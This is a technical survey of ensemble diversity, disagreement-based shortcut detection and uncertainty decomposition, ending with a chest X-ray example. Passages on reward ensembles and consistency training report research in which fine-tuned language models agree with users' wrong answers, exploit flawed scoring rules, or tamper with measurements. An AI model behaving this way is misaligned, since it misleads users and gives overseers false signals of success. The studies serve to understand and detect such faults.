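*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes reward ensembles whose members are independent draws from one training process and have bounded scores. As the ensemble grows, a language model tuned to its average score approaches the result of tuning to the process's expected reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. A large enough ensemble therefore comes close to tuning on the true reward if the expected reward equals it, but if the process tends to overrate long answers, the ensemble converges to that preference.

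The damage also depends on how strongly tuning follows the reward. The ideal tuned model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

(original probability of y) × e^(reward of y / λ),

where a smaller λ lets the model move further from its original behaviour. Suppose a short answer has a true reward of 1 and a long one 0, and the original model writes each half the time. With λ = 0.5, tuning to the true reward produces the short answer 88% of the time. If every reward model overrates the long answer by 2, the short answer appears only 12% of the time, however many reward models are averaged. With λ = 0.1, it almost disappears, at 0.005%.

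This account fits the finding that ensembles do better when their members are pretrained separately. If all members share one pretrained model, the errors particular to that model are part of the expected reward, so averaging can't remove them. Separate pretraining makes those errors vary between members, and they partly cancel. Errors that every pretraining run produces remain in both cases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles, so the support for this explanation comes from the earlier experiments.

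### Training a model to agree with itself

Some methods train a model to be consistent. For example, a model might generate several answers and then train on the one to which it assigns the highest probability. These methods need few or no labels, but they may reinforce a wrong rule that the model already applies consistently.

Consistency training can reinforce whichever behaviour is already more common. In a simplified case, training replaces each of a model's answers with the majority answer from three samples. A model that confirms users' wrong answers 70% of the time would do so 78% of the time after one round and 88% after two, while a model that starts at 30% would fall to 22% and then 12%.

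Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on 108 models fine-tuned to misbehave. One group of models learned from arithmetic conversations in which the user always proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. A model could fit these examples equally well by checking the arithmetic or by agreeing with the user. The researchers then tested the models with users who made mistakes, such as giving 8 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18.

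Consistency training reduced this misplaced agreement in only 25% of 174 runs. In Llama models without instruction tuning, it raised the rate by an average of 19.8 percentage points, while in instruction-tuned versions the average change was close to zero.

Training on one answer per question, with no selection or revision, did not increase misplaced agreement. Training on the most probable of three answers raised it by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8 points. This suggests that selection and revision contributed to the effect, not just training on the model's own text.

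Consistency training reduced other faults in most runs. Exploitation of flawed scoring rules fell in 63% of 175 runs, and harmful behaviour that had spread from narrow training examples fell in 72% of 160 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that these faults are less stable. When they compared training answers from a small and a large model, the answers differed about ten times as much for exploiting scoring rules as for agreeing with users.

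They also planted an explicit shortcut in restaurant reviews. In training, reviews that mentioned the ambiance tended to have scores of 3 or 4, and the researchers reversed this pattern in the test. Consistency training reduced reliance on the shortcut in about half of 173 runs, which is what we would expect if it had no systematic effect. The risk that it entrenches a shortcut is therefore clearest for the habit of agreeing with users, and the experiment does not show that it strengthens shortcuts in general.

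## Can training models to disagree expose a shortcut?

Forcing models to disagree can expose a shared shortcut if there are unlabelled pictures in which the cues conflict. Each model must still label the training pictures correctly, but training also penalises the models for giving the same answers on the unlabelled pictures. If they all tell cows from camels by the background, at least one must learn another rule that fits the training data, such as the animal's shape, to avoid this penalty. The models would then disagree about a cow on sand.

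### How DivDis works

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis, which they also explain with cows and camels. It uses one network with several outputs, called heads. The heads share the layers that turn a picture into features, and each makes its own prediction from those features. Training minimises

log loss on labelled pictures + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × label-frequency penalty,

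where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

The log loss keeps every head accurate on the training data. The mutual information, calculated from each pair of heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures, measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. A head could avoid this penalty by predicting "cow" for every unlabelled picture, since a constant prediction reveals nothing. The last term discourages this by penalising a head whose overall mix of predictions differs from the expected mix of labels.

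To choose a head after training, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. If two heads disagree about a cow on sand, one correct label is enough to choose between them. Labelling random pictures also works, but if the heads disagree on one picture in 20, it takes 20 labels on average to find a useful one.

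*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts* (2026) applies a similar strategy to systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. The strategy selects the example whose label would rule out the most remaining shortcuts. The paper estimates that random labelling would need about 20 times as many labels if the candidate rules disagree on one example in 20, but it gives no worst-case guarantee for the strategy.

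### Opposite answers can come from the same cue

Suppose one head answers "camel" for sand and "cow" for grass, while another does the reverse. They disagree on every picture, but both use only the background. This is why DivDis aims for statistical independence instead of maximum disagreement. If both heads predict each animal half the time and disagree on a fraction d of the pictures, their mutual information is

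1 − H(d) bits,

where H(d) is the entropy of a split between d and 1 − d. It is 1 bit if the heads always agree and also 1 bit if they always disagree, because either way one answer reveals the other. It is zero if they disagree on half the pictures.

Another approach is to compare which changes to the input affect each model. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts several copies of a trained model to unlabelled test images by making their predictions more confident. One version penalises copies whose entropy responds to the same changes in the image. This would penalise two copies that always make opposite forecasts, such as 0.9 and 0.1, because their entropy is the same and so responds identically.

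The experiments also show that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy here. Five runs of an earlier adaptation method ended up almost equally confident, with average entropy between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The diversified versions improved accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points over earlier methods. Some of that gain came from averaging several copies, which added 2.23 points in one test that used no diversity penalty.

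### D-BAT trains the models in sequence

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) train separate models one after another, a method they call D-BAT. The first model trains normally. The next must fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled pictures. The researchers found that training both at once was unstable.

If the two models give "cow" probabilities p₁ and p₂ for an unlabelled picture, the penalty is

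−log₂(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂).

The expression in brackets is the probability that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own forecast. When the first model is certain that a cow on sand is a camel, p₁ is 0 and the penalty becomes −log₂ p₂, which is the log loss the second model would have if the picture were labelled "cow". D-BAT therefore treats the opposite of the first model's answer as a label, which is correct for a cow on sand but wrong for a cow on grass.

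Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two equally predictive cues, the second model learns the cue the first one ignored. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the cues appear in different combinations. They warn that poorly chosen unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled pictures come from a different camera, for example, a model could recognise the camera and reverse its background rule for those pictures, without learning anything about shape.

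### Results on birds, digits and photographs

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds after removing every training picture whose background conflicted with the bird, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Every method in the table used two heads or models.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
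|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with labels used to choose a member | 36.0% |
| Earlier method that pushes models to respond to different features | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Using labels to choose a member of the ordinary ensemble hardly improved results, presumably because both members relied on the background. Labels can help identify a good rule only if at least one member has learned it.

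With 4 labelled pictures from the target data, DivDis also outperformed two methods that used 128. One added the labelled pictures to the training set, and the other used them to retrain only the network's last layer. But DivDis had trained on a large set of unlabelled target pictures, which the other two methods did not use, so the comparison overstates how much it achieved with 4 labels alone.

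On the original Waterbirds data, where some training pictures have conflicting backgrounds, DivDis's advantage depended on how the researchers tuned each method. When they tuned for average accuracy, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 62.5% for the best of three alternatives. When they used labels for the four groups to tune for worst-group accuracy, the best alternative reached 86.7% and DivDis 85.6%. With the same kind of tuning on photographs of celebrities, the best alternative reached 81.1% and DivDis 55.0%.

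D-BAT also recovered cues that ordinarily trained models did not use. Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on digits whose colour matched their label, then tested them on randomly coloured digits. Ordinary training gave 12.3% accuracy, while the better of two D-BAT models reached 90.2%. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but only to 58.0% when they showed other subjects, such as frogs and cats.

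D-BAT can also make an ensemble less confident about unfamiliar pictures. In another experiment, models learned five of the CIFAR-10 classes, and D-BAT used the other five as unlabelled data. On pictures from CIFAR-100, an ordinary ensemble often gave its chosen label a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT's probabilities were mostly below 0.7. D-BAT's accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

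### How often the cues conflict

D-BAT and DivDis work best with different unlabelled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the digit and photograph indicated different labels in the unlabelled images. D-BAT did best when they always conflicted, and DivDis when they conflicted half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the rate of conflict moved away from each method's best level.

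The difference comes from the formulas. Suppose one model has learned shape and the other background, the pair of rules we want to find. The table shows how the methods would treat this pair if both animals and both backgrounds were equally common and the models were fully confident.

| Unlabelled pictures with conflicting cues | DivDis penalty for the pair | Pictures on which D-BAT pushes the shape model towards the wrong answer |
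|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0% |

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, prove the general result for two cues. The intended pair minimises DivDis's mutual information only if the cues are independent in the unlabelled data, and it minimises D-BAT's penalty only if the cues always conflict there.

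Their own method, ACE, requires the user to specify a minimum share of pictures on which the cues conflict. It then selects that share of the unlabelled pictures, taking those on which the heads already differ most, and trains the heads to differ more on those pictures only. The heads can still agree about an ordinary cow on grass. Across six data sets, ACE outperformed the other methods when the assumed minimum was correct and close to the true share. It performed poorly when the user assumed 50% and conflicts were rarer.

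### Why more models do not solve the problem

Disagreement alone is weak evidence of which rules are worth learning. If two unlabelled pictures both show cows on sand, three models could answer "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel". Any two of them agree on at most one picture, so they are diverse, but none gets more than one picture right. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n unlabelled inputs with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 diverse models, none of them more than 50% accurate.

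The network's architecture and pretraining must therefore favour sensible rules. In tests on Waterbirds and photographs of household and office objects, the second-best network was up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the best. Good performance on ImageNet did not reliably predict which network would be best for these tasks.

The best architecture also depended on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets for the same training data and applied D-BAT with two architectures. On one set, a plain feed-forward network reached 89.2% and a ResNet 56.7%. On the other, the ResNet reached 77.0% and the plain network 55.4%.

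Adding models did not make up for a poor choice. In one Waterbirds test, D-BAT's best model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether the researchers trained two, three, four or five models. DivDis did not improve meaningfully either, and its performance fell when they increased the number of heads to as many as 64.

### Disagreement without separate unlabelled data

Suitable unlabelled pictures are hard to find for a dataset as varied as ImageNet. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) instead train models to disagree on difficult training pictures. Their method, SED, weights each picture in proportion to the ensemble's loss on it and applies a version of D-BAT's penalty to a random pair of models at each step. To save computation, they trained only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

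An ensemble of five SED models classified 48.7% of ImageNet-R's artistic renderings correctly, compared with 44.7% for a single model. However, ordinary ensembles with varied training settings also performed well, and did better than SED on some measures.

To detect unfamiliar images, the researchers took the highest probability any model gave each label and added these up across labels. If all models are fully confident, this score equals the number of different answers. In the version that best detected corrupted images, the five models gave an average of 5.00 different answers even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the version's accuracy on those photographs was 1.0%. It could still detect corruption because the score was slightly lower for ordinary photographs (3.98) than for mildly or severely corrupted ones (4.16 and 4.46). A user who took disagreement as a sign of an uncertain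 label would have doubted the labels of nearly all the photographs.

A less extreme version, tuned to detect unfamiliar subjects, was 82.9% accurate, compared with 85.4% for a single model. Training models to disagree can therefore help detect unusual images without a large loss of accuracy, but how much the models disagree depends heavily on how strongly training encourages it.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) presents a method that blurs about 30% of the training images and trains several heads to disagree on them, while keeping the heads accurate on the clean images. A blurred image may still have an obvious label, so disagreement on it doesn't necessarily mean that the heads use different cues.

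### What does forced disagreement prove?

If two models fit the training data equally well but label a new picture differently, then the training data and the choice of network do not determine the picture's label. The disagreement is evidence of underspecification, but it does not show which model is right.

For flexible networks, disagreement is weak evidence even of underspecification. Such a network can memorise the training pictures and give almost any labels to the unlabelled ones, so models trained to disagree may do so about an ordinary picture of a cow. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that models can learn to disagree on the basis of unrelated features. Disagreement is more informative if the models also do well on held-out pictures and researchers can identify the cue each model uses. For the images that joined digits to photographs, Lee and colleagues highlighted the parts that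 influenced each head and found that one focused on the digit and the other on the photograph.

Prior knowledge can sometimes replace new labels. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on measurement tampering, in which a system makes a bad outcome look good by altering the measurements. In the trusted training data, good measurements always came with a good outcome. In the untrusted data, they could also result from tampering, but a good outcome never came with bad measurements. If two heads disagree, the one predicting a bad outcome should therefore be right. On one of two tasks, ACE came within 1 percentage point of the best method's detection score.

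A search for disagreement can find none even when more than one rule fits the data. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that two existing disagreement losses can fail to maximise disagreement even when optimised perfectly. D-BAT's loss isn't guaranteed to maximise it either. The replacement loss they propose found more disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested, so a search with the older losses would often have underestimated how far models could differ.

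### When the training labels are noisy

Forcing models to disagree can make label noise look like conflict. In the earlier example, 20% of the training labels are wrong and the background-based model gives "camel" a probability of 0.8 for a cow on sand. D-BAT's penalty is lowest if the next model gives "cow" a probability of 1, although the noisy labels justify only 0.8. Measured disagreement would then be 0.61 bits instead of the previous 0.28.

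The same can happen with an ambiguous silhouette. If the first model gives "camel" a probability of 0.55, the penalty favours a second model that is certain of "cow", and measured disagreement can rise from 0 to 0.35 bits. These are extreme cases, because the log loss on similar training pictures would move the second model's prediction back towards an even split.

SED may be especially sensitive to wrong labels because it gives more weight to training pictures with a higher loss. If an ensemble gives the correct animal a probability of 0.95, its loss is about 58 times higher if the picture is mislabelled than if it is labelled correctly. With 5% of labels wrong, the mislabelled pictures would receive about three quarters of the total weight, and training would push the models to disagree about clear pictures. Rubinstein and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the ImageNet-R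 pictures with the most disagreement were often ambiguous. One, labelled "cowboy hat", could also have been labelled "comic book".

The closest experimental evidence comes from the original Waterbirds data. If a head classifies images by background, a correctly labelled waterbird on land contradicts its prediction, just as a labelling error would. Daniels and colleagues trained D-BAT on these data, and it identified the birds with an average accuracy of only 60.2%, with wide variation between runs. Accuracy rose to 89.6% when they gave one model the bird labels and the other the true background labels. These apparent errors follow a pattern, so the experiment doesn't show what effect random errors would have.

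*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) addresses disagreement among annotators with a diversity term that can either encourage or discourage differences between models. It found that preserving differences worked best when annotators had genuinely different interpretations, while reducing them worked better when the variation came from the structure of the data, such as extreme class imbalance. Neither setting suits data that mix coherent and unreliable annotations, which the paper lists as a limitation.

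Label noise also affects the choice between models after training. If two heads always contradict each other on the selected pictures and each new label has a 20% chance of being wrong, choosing a head based on a single label gives the wrong one 20% of the time. Using the majority of five independent labels reduces this to about 6%, and using the majority of 15 reduces it to about 0.4%. But the pictures with the greatest disagreement may also be the most ambiguous ones, whose labels are least reliable.

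## Which tests separate ambiguous data from shortcut learning?

Separating ambiguous data from shortcut learning usually requires both collecting new labels, to see whether people agree about an input, and altering images, to see which cue the models use. Training models to disagree can also help by showing that other rules fit the data, but it doesn't show which rule the original models learned.

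### Repeated labels

The basic test for ambiguity is to have several people label the same input independently. If they stay divided as more labels come in, the input is ambiguous, at least to them. If nearly all of them agree, the uncertainty in a forecast comes from the models, and any contradictory labels in the training data were probably mistakes.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* why one label per input can't show whether the data is ambiguous. Suppose that for every X-ray in a large group, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Either all the X-rays are unclear, or half clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, and the model can't tell them apart. If one doctor labels each X-ray, half the labels are "cast" in both cases. If two doctors label each X-ray independently, they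 disagree on half of the unclear X-rays and none of the clear ones.

Two labels per picture can show whether a group of pictures is ambiguous, but judging a single picture takes more labels. If people are evenly divided about it, two labels agree half the time by chance, while five all agree only about 6% of the time. A few dissenting labels are weak evidence of ambiguity, because if annotators make mistakes 5% of the time, 50 labels of a perfectly clear picture will include at least one wrong one 92% of the time. The share of labels that disagree with the majority is more informative. CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, has labels from more than 50 people for each picture, enough to estimate that share.

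A lasting split in the labels can also come from the annotators. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) treats each label as a draw from a pool of annotators who may have different standards. If 60% of the pool always counts a certain joke as abuse and 40% never does, collecting more labels measures the split more precisely but doesn't reduce it. Asking the same people again after they have forgotten their first answers would help tell fixed standards from guessing, because only people who had guessed would often change their answers.

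Agreement among annotators can also mislead, since they may all make the same mistake. Some labels can't be repeated at all. Ahdritz and colleagues note, for example, that a health outcome happens only once per patient.

The models' own uncertainty estimates are a poor substitute for these labels. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) compared an ensemble's estimates with human disagreement about facial expressions. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.657 with that disagreement, and the epistemic estimate had one of 0.586, so a high value of either could mean that a face is ambiguous.

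### Training on pairs of labels

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated labels to train a model that estimates its own error. The model predicts the labels two people gave the same picture, and it can use the first label when predicting the second. If the model has already learned how people label that picture, the first label adds no information, so a change in its prediction shows that it was missing something about the picture.

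For a label y, the estimated variance is

V(y) = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y)),

where p(y) is the probability the model gives y before looking, and p(y | y) is the probability it gives y for the second label after seeing that the first was y. In the cast example, p(y) is 0.5. If all the X-rays are unclear, a first vote for a cast leaves the second at 0.5, so V is 0. If every X-ray is clear but the model can't tell which kind it has, the first vote raises the second to 1, so V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated on pairs, V equals its average squared error on such inputs.

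The experiments used CIFAR-10H and a harder version that adds classes and scrambles the pixels in the middle of each picture. The table gives the estimated variance and the actual squared error, both summed over the classes.

| Method | Estimate | Actual error | Estimate, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
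| Pair training, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training, network designed to track distance from the training data | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's variance was the same in both versions although its error nearly tripled. The estimates from pair training rose with the error.

However, the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so a shortcut can pass this test. If every training picture with sand has two "camel" labels, the model gives "camel" a probability of 1 for a cow on sand. Showing the model a first "camel" label can't raise that probability, so V is 0. Pairs of labels help only if the labelled pictures include some on which the shortcut fails.

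Ahdritz and colleagues later extended the method to any number k of labels per input and showed that two are enough for a decomposition based on squared loss. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs to check and correct the variance of an existing ensemble after adding a little noise to its outputs. The error of this check shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs.

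Researchers can also use annotator disagreement to train a separate output for ambiguity, as Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) show in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. On restaurant reviews, the ambiguity output of their smallest model had a rank correlation of 0.742 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.345 for an ordinary deep ensemble. Their model had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on that kind of disagreement. Its epistemic estimate still comes from disagreement between predictors that share one frozen language model, so it would miss a shortcut common to all of them.

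### Images with conflicting cues

Images whose cues point to different labels, like the small blue triangle, show which cue a model follows. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues made such images by giving one object the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) recounts that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet more often chose the texture's category, while people more often chose the shape's.

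According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), the test has 1,280 images made from 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources. Its score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

A network that gives 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers has a shape bias of 0.25. A network that gives 20 and 60 has the same score, although 94% of its answers match neither cue. The score should therefore be reported with the number of answers that match neither.

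*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the original finding, arguing that the "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline, and covered more of the image than the shape did. People in the original study chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* adds that the test measures which cue a network follows when the two conflict, not how much it depends on each in ordinary pictures. A network that follows texture in this test may still have detected the shape.

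One has to score each ensemble member separately, because members that share a shortcut agree on these images, as they would on a red 5. Members can also disagree on artificial images just because the images look strange, so disagreement is more convincing evidence that they rely on different cues if each member consistently follows one cue across many images. Real photographs with conflicting cues, such as cows on beaches, avoid this problem when enough of them exist.

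### Editing one cue at a time

Suppose five models all give "camel" a probability of 1 for an image of a cow on sand. If replacing only the sand with grass makes all five switch to "cow", the background must have determined their answer. Disagreement between the models is 0 before and after the edit, so the evidence for the shortcut is the change in each model's prediction. If only some of the models switch, the models use different cues.

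The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues suggests related tests, including deleting the object from the image. If all five models still predict "camel" when only sand remains, the background is enough to produce that prediction.

As with recolouring a 5, the test relies on knowing that the edited cue is irrelevant to the label. If the forecast for an ambiguous silhouette is near 0.5, changing an irrelevant background should not change it.

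An edit that leaves the forecasts unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes them. If the models can predict "camel" from either sand or a desert sky, replacing only the sand has no effect, even though both are shortcuts. An edit can also change more than intended, or leave marks that the models react to. To help rule this out, researchers can make a similar edit to something irrelevant, such as a rock, and check that the forecasts stay the same.

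### Why early learning is only a warning

Editing requires a suspected cue, and the order in which a network learns its examples can suggest one. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) measure how easy an image is by its "prediction depth". At each layer of the network, they find the 29 training images with the most similar features and take a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the result stays the same.

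Researchers added a white patch to images of ten handwritten Japanese characters, with the patch's position determined by the character. The average depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06. A network trained with the patch classified about 8% of the original images correctly, which is no better than guessing, while a network trained without it classified about 98% correctly.

The patch also lowered the average entropy of the individual members of an ensemble of linear models from 1.04 to 0.107. This average corresponds to the aleatoric term and doesn't measure disagreement among the members. Someone who read it as a measure of ambiguity would wrongly conclude that the patch had made the characters much clearer, when their legibility hadn't changed.

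In the data sets with shortcuts that Murali and colleagues examined, the suspicious pattern appeared within two passes through the training data, so the check requires little training. But early learning shows only that a cue is easy to learn. Handwritten digits had a low average depth of 2.2 even without a planted shortcut. Murali and colleagues therefore treat low depth as suspicious mainly when the task is hard for people, and then use heat maps to see which part of the image the early layers respond to.

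Some misleading cues are harmless because they are harder to learn than the correct cue. Murali and colleagues joined pairs of images so that both halves predicted the label in training, then blanked out the top half in the test.

| Top half (depth) | Bottom half (depth) | Accuracy without the top half |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99% |
| Digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 51% |
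| Japanese character with a patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 69% |

Guessing would give 50%. The last result had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points over four runs, and Murali and colleagues report that different random seeds led to different cues.

Ambiguous images should show the opposite pattern. For two classes, Murali and colleagues leave an image's depth undefined if the neighbours' vote in any of the last three layers is close to even, which with 29 neighbours means 12 to 17 votes for each class. An ambiguous image's depth may stay undefined until the end of training, but the same may happen with a clear image of a rare kind, and only new labels would tell the two apart.

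### New seeds or new data?

Retraining can show what a disagreement depends on, but it matters what changes between the models. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) compares two kinds of ensemble for medical image segmentation, the task of marking which parts of a scan belong to which organ. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seed, while each member of a five-fold cross-validation ensemble trains on a different 80% of the data. Seven of the 14 studies checked for the paper called a cross-validation ensemble a deep ensemble.

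Suppose a training set contains one picture of a cow on sand, and that picture is enough for a network to learn the shape rule. In an ensemble trained with different seeds, all five members train on the picture and agree on "cow" for a new cow on sand. If the ensemble is built by cross-validation instead, one member never trains on the picture and predicts "camel", so measured disagreement is 0.72 bits. Changing the seed tests whether the prediction depends on randomness in training, and cross-validation tests whether it also depends on which examples the model was trained on. If the data contain no cows on sand, both ensembles may agree on "camel".

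Kirscher and colleagues compared deep ensembles with cross-validation on three collections of scans that several experts had annotated. Both methods marked the organs about equally well, but the deep ensembles' calibration errors were 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points lower. On two of the collections, uncertainty from cross-validation correlated slightly more strongly with the variation between experts than uncertainty from deep ensembles did (0.503 against 0.492, and 0.737 against 0.729).

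They recommend deep ensembles for finding failures and cross-validation ensembles for modelling ambiguity. The support for the second recommendation is weak, because the differences are tiny and the correlations use the entropy of the average forecast, which measures total uncertainty rather than disagreement. Each member of the deep ensembles also had a quarter more training data, which may explain some of their better calibration. Training both kinds is more useful for diagnosis. Disagreement that appears only under cross-validation suggests that the answer depends on a few training examples, which are worth inspecting for wrong labels or rare combinations of cues.

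### Which labels do the members dispute?

A single disagreement score doesn't show which labels the members disagree about. Toure and Stephens score each label separately, dividing the variance of its probability across members by twice its average probability. These scores add up approximately to the measured disagreement. Suppose two members give three diagnoses probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The first two diagnoses each contribute 0.018 bits and the third contributes nothing. If the second and third columns were swapped, total disagreement would be the same, but the members would disagree about the third diagnosis instead of the second, which matters if the third is an emergency.

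The scores are zero when all members divide their probability in the same way, and also when they share a shortcut. If the members use different cues, the scores should be highest for the labels those cues indicate. Disagreement between "cow" and "camel" therefore suggests looking for something that separates the two in training. It doesn't identify the cue, though, and memorised label errors can cause the same disagreement.

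The approximation is poor when confident members contradict each other. If one is certain of "cow" and the other of "camel", the scores add up to 0.72 bits instead of 1. Toure and Stephens provide a check for unreliable scores based on how lopsided the forecasts are, but these forecasts are perfectly symmetric, so the check doesn't catch the error. They also give an exact formula for each label k,

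M_k = average of p_k log₂(p_k / average p_k),

which correctly assigns 0.5 bits to each animal. They prefer the approximate score because M_k can still be very small for rare labels. They also found that their scores worked less well when they started from pretrained networks.

### Causes and test results

The table shows the result to expect from each cause in a simple case. This assumes that the members have learned the label frequencies for ambiguous inputs and that the two cues conflict in the picture being tested.

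| Test | Ambiguous input | Members use different cues | All members use the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated independent labels | People stay divided | People agree, and some members are wrong | People agree, and all members are wrong |
| Images with conflicting cues | Not informative, since each cue must be clear | Members split by cue | All members follow the shortcut |
| Editing only the suspected shortcut | Forecasts stay near an even split | Some members change their answer | All members change their answer |
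| Training dynamics | Late or unsettled learning | Different runs learn different cues first | Early learning in every run |
| New seeds and new subsets | Little disagreement in either | Disagreement with new seeds, and usually with new subsets | Little disagreement, unless some subsets lack the few counterexamples |
| Scores for each label | Near zero | High for the labels the cues indicate | Near zero |

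A real case can involve both ambiguous data and a shortcut. When an X-ray is hard to read and also contains a shortcut, the experts disagree but the models all agree.

### A chest X-ray classifier and a drain

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray as thin white lines. In training data the drain predicts the diagnosis, but patients who still need treatment don't have one.

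The first step is to compare patients with and without chest drains. Murali and colleagues trained a classifier on a large public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It scored a randomly chosen pneumothorax patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy patient 94% of the time when the pneumothorax patients had drains, but only 74% of the time when they did not. The healthy patients were the same in both comparisons. Heat maps also showed early layers responding to drains. These results are consistent with the classifier using drains as a shortcut, but patients with drains may also have had larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see.

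The comparison also depends on knowing which patients have a drain, which the NIH collection doesn't record. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) used a detector that found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate overall. If 10% of X-rays show a drain and the detector is equally accurate on them, about 22% of the X-rays it flags have no drain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) kept only the X-rays that its detector scored very high or very low, which reduces these errors but leaves out the less obvious drains.

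The next step is to find an X-ray on which the drain is misleading, such as one from a patient who has a drain to remove fluid but has no pneumothorax. Several radiologists first read the X-ray independently. If they disagree, the image is ambiguous and a confident forecast is unjustified, whatever its cause. If they all see no pneumothorax, an editor erases the drain and, as a control, a monitoring cable. The table shows what a five-member ensemble would do if each member used one cue with complete confidence.

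| Version of the X-ray | All five use the drain | Three use the drain, two use the lung |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 5 predict pneumothorax, 0 bits of disagreement | 3 of 5, 0.97 bits |
| Cable erased | 5 of 5, 0 bits | 3 of 5, 0.97 bits |
| Drain erased | 0 of 5, 0 bits | 0 of 5, 0 bits |

In the first column, disagreement stays at zero, so only the change from five wrong answers to none reveals the shared shortcut. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) presents a way to automate such edits for drains and pacemakers.

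The opposite edit removes a pneumothorax and keeps the drain. If the models still predict pneumothorax, the drain alone is enough to produce that prediction. This edit is harder to get right. In *RadEdit* (2023), an earlier editor removed the drain along with the pneumothorax, so either removal could have changed the forecast. RadEdit avoids this by using outlines of both regions. Even so, blinded readers in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) judged 240 edits from each of several editors and accepted 82.1% of RadEdit's, compared with 93.3% of the newer method's. Radiologists should therefore check the edited X-rays before anyone interprets the forecasts.

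An ensemble of simpler models is not an easy way to tell ambiguous data from shortcut learning. Murali and colleagues tried an ensemble of small convolutional networks, and its heat maps didn't reveal the drains. When they trained one of these small networks to detect drains, it scored 0.58, where guessing would score 0.5.

If erasing the drain lowers the forecasts across many patients and erasing cables doesn't, the classifier relies on the drain. If neither edit has an effect, larger pneumothoraces among the treated patients become the more likely explanation for the gap between 94% and 74%, although the classifier might also be using another sign of treatment that nobody has edited.

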